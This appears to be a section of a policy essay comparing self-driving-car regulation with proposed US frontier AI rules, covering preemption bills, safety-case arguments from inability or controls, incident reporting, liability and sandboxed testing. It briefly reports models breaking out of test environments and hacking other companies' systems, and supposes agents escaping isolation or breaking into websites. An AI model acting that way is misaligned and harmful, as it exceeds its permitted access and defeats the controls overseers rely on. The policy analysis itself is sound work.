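The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 offers car makers freedom from some state rules if they prepare a safety case. The nearest AI equivalent was a House draft released in June, which would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft in September included a duty of care, gave the federal government power to block unsafe models, and overrode state AI laws.

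Developers would gain from a single set of rules, but opponents feared they would gain too much. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), consumer and safety groups asked the Senate not to give up "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Anthropic faced similar criticism over its own bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. The company promised revisions after the criticism, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. By December none of the three main federal proposals would have overridden stronger state laws.

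The bargain also depends on what a developer can prove in a safety case. Joshua Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that the model is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability gets weaker as models improve. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says that models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A developer relying on controls would therefore have to explain why its own would work. AI developers have no record of avoided catastrophes comparable to the hundreds of millions of miles that Waymo can use to support its safety case.

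### Which lessons carry over

Compulsory reporting is the measure that transfers best to frontier AI. Lawsuits, recalls and permit suspensions all depended on outsiders learning what had gone wrong, and this is just as true of AI. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But it defines those incidents mostly as deaths, injuries and serious signs of catastrophic risk, so developers might not have to report an agent that broke into a website without hurting anyone. To calculate incident rates, regulators would also need to know how much agents are used, for instance how many hours they run with internet access. IIHS lacked this kind of data for Waymo's rivals, so it could not calculate their rates.

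The case for publishing approval criteria early is nearly as strong. Drone companies and makers of new medical devices lost months finding out what regulators wanted, and American AI developers complain of the same problem. The government could keep the details of dangerous tests secret and still publish which models need review, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal.

Liability's safety benefits carry over only partly to frontier AI. Liability is most promising where an identifiable person suffers a harm that a court can trace to a model, as in the suits over suicides, or where an agent damages a company's computers. Even there, medical device research suggests that the threat of lawsuits works best on companies with a lot to lose. It offers much less protection against a small developer that publishes its model's weights, or against harm spread thinly over millions of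 people.

Permission to test that depends on location also works less well for AI. An isolated computer system is the closest equivalent of Amazon's remote test site in Canada, but an agent that escapes can reach the whole internet. Regulators could still allow freer testing inside such systems if someone other than the developer had checked the isolation.

The argument for launching early and learning from mistakes does not apply to the most dangerous capabilities. Kalra and Groves could weigh early crashes against later lives saved because each crash would harm only a few people, and engineers could correct the software before the next one. The same reasoning may suit a model that drafts letters or answers tax questions, but it fails for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the first serious mistake could kill more people than decades of car crashes.
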